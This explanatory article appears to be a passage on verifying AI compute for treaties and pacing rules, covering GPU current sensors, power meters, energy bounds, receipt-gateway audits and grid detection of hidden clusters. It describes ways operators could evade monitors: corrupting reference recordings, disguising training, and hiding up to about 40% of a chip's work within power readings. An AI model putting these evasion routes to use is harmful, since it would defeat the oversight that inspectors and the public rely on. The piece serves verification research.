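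An alarm means the GPU did something undeclared, not necessarily training. Ordinary scientific-style calculations kept the monitor in alarm 99.8% of the time. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which leads to questions and may have an innocent explanation. The study didn't test whether the monitor would detect an operator serving a different model from the declared one, so a current sensor can't yet replace a model hash.

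### When the reference recording is wrong

The method depends on the reference, the recordings of declared work from which the model learns. If inspectors forget to record one kind of declared work, the mistake is usually obvious. When the reference covered only the writing of answers, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of idle time.

A corrupt reference can go unnoticed. If the operator runs training while the inspectors record the reference, the model may learn to classify training as normal, or the threshold may rise until training no longer exceeds it. In both cases the monitor correctly raises no alarm during declared work, but it also raises none during hidden training.

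An honest mistake can have the same effect. When Kimpson used idle time to set the threshold but left it out of the model's examples, the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms. Inspectors can check for this by running some training themselves. The faulty monitor flagged 0.17% of known training, and the working one flagged all of it. But some corrupt references passed this check and still missed disguised training, so the inspectors would also have to make sure no training takes place while they record. They would need to record on several days, because a reference from one short session flagged 29% of the windows when the GPU did the same kind of work on other days.

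### How much hidden work a power meter can miss

One meter for a whole building would be simpler than a sensor on every GPU. Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated such a meter in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026). In a typical large training run, thousands of GPUs calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Serving many customers doesn't produce this rhythm. From five minutes of readings, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It needs only about two readings per second. Within a day, it also detected 87% of runs that used the most effective disguise, which nearly doubled the computation needed to reach the same result in a small experiment. But other equipment with a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm, and nobody has tried the method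 on a real data centre.

Measuring the amount of hidden work is harder. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, a second 2026 study by Kimpson, Baker and Graham, reports that an operation in a common 16-bit number format used between 1.10 and 2.19 trillionths of a joule on an NVIDIA A100, depending mostly on the numbers involved. A chip that used 219 joules for its calculations could therefore have done anywhere between 100 trillion and 199 trillion operations.

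The researchers calculated how much hidden work a power reading can't rule out, as a share of what the chip could do in that time. Each row of the table keeps the conditions in the rows above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes, besides the power reading | Hidden work that remains possible |
|---|---|
| The declared work really ran, in the declared number format | up to 116% |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from rerunning it at a known clock speed | up to 34% |
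| Hidden work costs at least as much energy as a small AI model that the researchers measured | up to 7.1% |
| The chip was in use the whole time, so its idle power was not at its lowest | up to 5.9% |

The top figure exceeds 100% because hidden work could use a faster number format than the declared work. It is a worst case, but in a test the researchers hid work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity. The 5.9% is a best case that requires knowing the chip's clock speed, which no inspector can yet measure from outside. Without the clock speed, rerunning the declared work leaves the limit near 100%. The third row depends on an assumption about the cheater that an inspector can't check. The measurements also came from the chip's own energy counter, and a meter on the power cable would be less precise.

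### Checking receipts against outside records

A power reading is therefore much more informative if the verifier also has a detailed account of the declared work. The operator's receipts can supply part of that account, and the outside records can expose errors in the receipts. Suppose that the clinic's provider has 1,000 GPUs, a gateway like the one described above and a current sensor on every GPU. An auditor could make these comparisons:

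| Mismatch | Suspicious explanation | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Data left the building, but there is no receipt | The operator left an inference out of its log | The data were not an AI answer |
| There is a receipt, but no matching data left | The operator invented the receipt | Someone used the answer inside the building |
| The GPUs were busier than the receipts explain | Undeclared work | Inefficient software or long prompts |
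| The GPU was idle when the receipt says it answered | Another machine wrote the answer | The receipt's clock was wrong |
| A rerun gives a clearly different answer | A cheaper or altered model | Missing settings in the receipt |

Suppose the receipts for one day add up to 120 billion tokens. At 2,000 tokens per second per GPU, that takes about 16,700 GPU-hours. The current sensors show that the GPUs were busy for 22,800 of the day's 24,000 GPU-hours, which leaves about 6,100 for the operator to explain. The auditor could rerun a sample of the requests on the same type of GPU to see whether the declared work is simply slower than the assumed speed. If it isn't, the auditor can look at what kind of work the sensors recorded during the unexplained hours.

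The gateway's hashes would also help when an attestation key leaks. In the earlier example, a thief who stole a key in June could forge a receipt dated 15 March. But the forged answer would have to match the hashes of the data that left the building in March, which the verifier has held since then. The check works even if nobody knows when the key leaked. The check does not expose a receipt that named the wrong model from the start, because that receipt would match the traffic.

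An auditor couldn't directly compare the hash in an AIR receipt with the gateway's hashes, because the receipt contains a hash of the whole answer, while the gateway hashes packets, including their formatting. The operator would have to supply the stored data so that the auditor could compute both. If a service encrypts prompts all the way into a TEE, the gateway would hash the encrypted data. Cankaya and colleagues expect the operator to keep the decryption keys, but a confidential service is designed so that the operator doesn't have them. The attested workload or the customer would have to release the keys for an audit.

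### Machines that nobody declared

These comparisons work only for machines that inspectors know about. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) examined whether electricity records could reveal unknown machines. With cooling, 16 H100 GPUs draw about 26 kilowatts around the clock, roughly as much as 20 American households. About 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States average more than 25 kilowatts. But most businesses use much less power at night. In a sample of 796 buildings with an average load above 50 kilowatts, only 0.8% had a nearly constant load.

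An electricity company in British Columbia has done something similar. Cannabis growers, with loads about as large as a 16-GPU cluster's, were stealing power at some 4,000 sites. The utility compared the power leaving its substations with the readings of its customers' meters, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

A cluster inside a larger business would not stand out in this way, so inspectors would have to visit possible hosts. In many of Parshall's scenarios, this would take about as many visits as the roughly 30,000 workplace-safety inspections the US government carries out each year. Parshall leaves out sites that generate their own power.

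*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI treaties, is more sceptical. It argues that even a 10-megawatt AI site, with about 10,000 H100s, blends in with other large users of electricity, and that the method depends on the utility's cooperation. The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because Parshall uses electricity records to choose which sites to inspect and doesn't treat them as proof. The need for cooperation is the more serious objection. A government could require its own utilities to hand over data, but a treaty inspector would depend on the government under inspection.

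### The debate on pacing AI development

In 2026 outside records became part of a debate on "pacing", or deliberately delaying the development of more capable AI. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how they divide their computing power among AI research, safety research and outside customers, and that independent auditors check the reports. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants pacing to begin as soon as possible.

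Lifland argues that almost every pacing rule depends on such checks, even rules that don't mention computing power. For example, if companies had to wait before using a new model internally, a company could break the rule on machines that nobody monitored. Auditors would therefore have to confirm that the known machines do what the company reports and that the company has no others.

Receipts and a gateway could provide good evidence about the share of computing power that serves customers, because answers to customers leave the building. Research is harder to check because most of its results stay inside. Current sensors might separate training from serving, but safety research and other AI research can involve nearly the same calculations, so an auditor would probably have to read the code or interview staff. Power readings alone are also too imprecise to enforce strict limits. Lifland's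 examples include a rule limiting research to 10% of a company's computing power, but in the A100 test, work using 40% of a single chip's computing power was hidden.

Some research needs very little hardware. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an estimate that developers worked out about half of the new methods behind two leading models with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. Eight is half the size of the smallest cluster in Parshall's study. Researchers would still need much more computing power to confirm that an idea works in a large model, and sensors have a better chance of detecting that. Many of the 28 measures that Scher says could support a treaty, such as whistleblower protection, resident auditors and search warrants, need no new hardware.

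Several groups are working on the equipment. Kimpson's recordings came from a GPU that the engineering company Amodo Design had fitted with sensors for this kind of research. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026), published in *Time*, reports on a small group of engineers who develop such technology. The May 2026 workshop described in *AViD Workshop 2026* drew more than 100 researchers and engineers, and its topics included analogue sensors and re-execution. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* (Cankaya) describes a smaller meeting where about 40 people drew up plans for verifying future treaties.

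None of this equipment is ready for a treaty. In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026) concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites, and that better verification tools would allow the data centres to reopen. The author is not an expert, but the studies above support the conclusion because the gateway exists only on paper, the building-wide meter exists only in simulation, and the current sensor has monitored only one GPU.

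Voluntary disclosures could start sooner, because a cooperative company can show auditors its own job records while engineers improve the sensors. For agreements between states, a commenter on the LessWrong post *a system overview for near term low trust ии compute* suggests verifying inference first and auditing finished models until the tools for verifying training are ready. The gateway suits this approach because Cankaya and colleagues designed it for data centres that run inference for customers.
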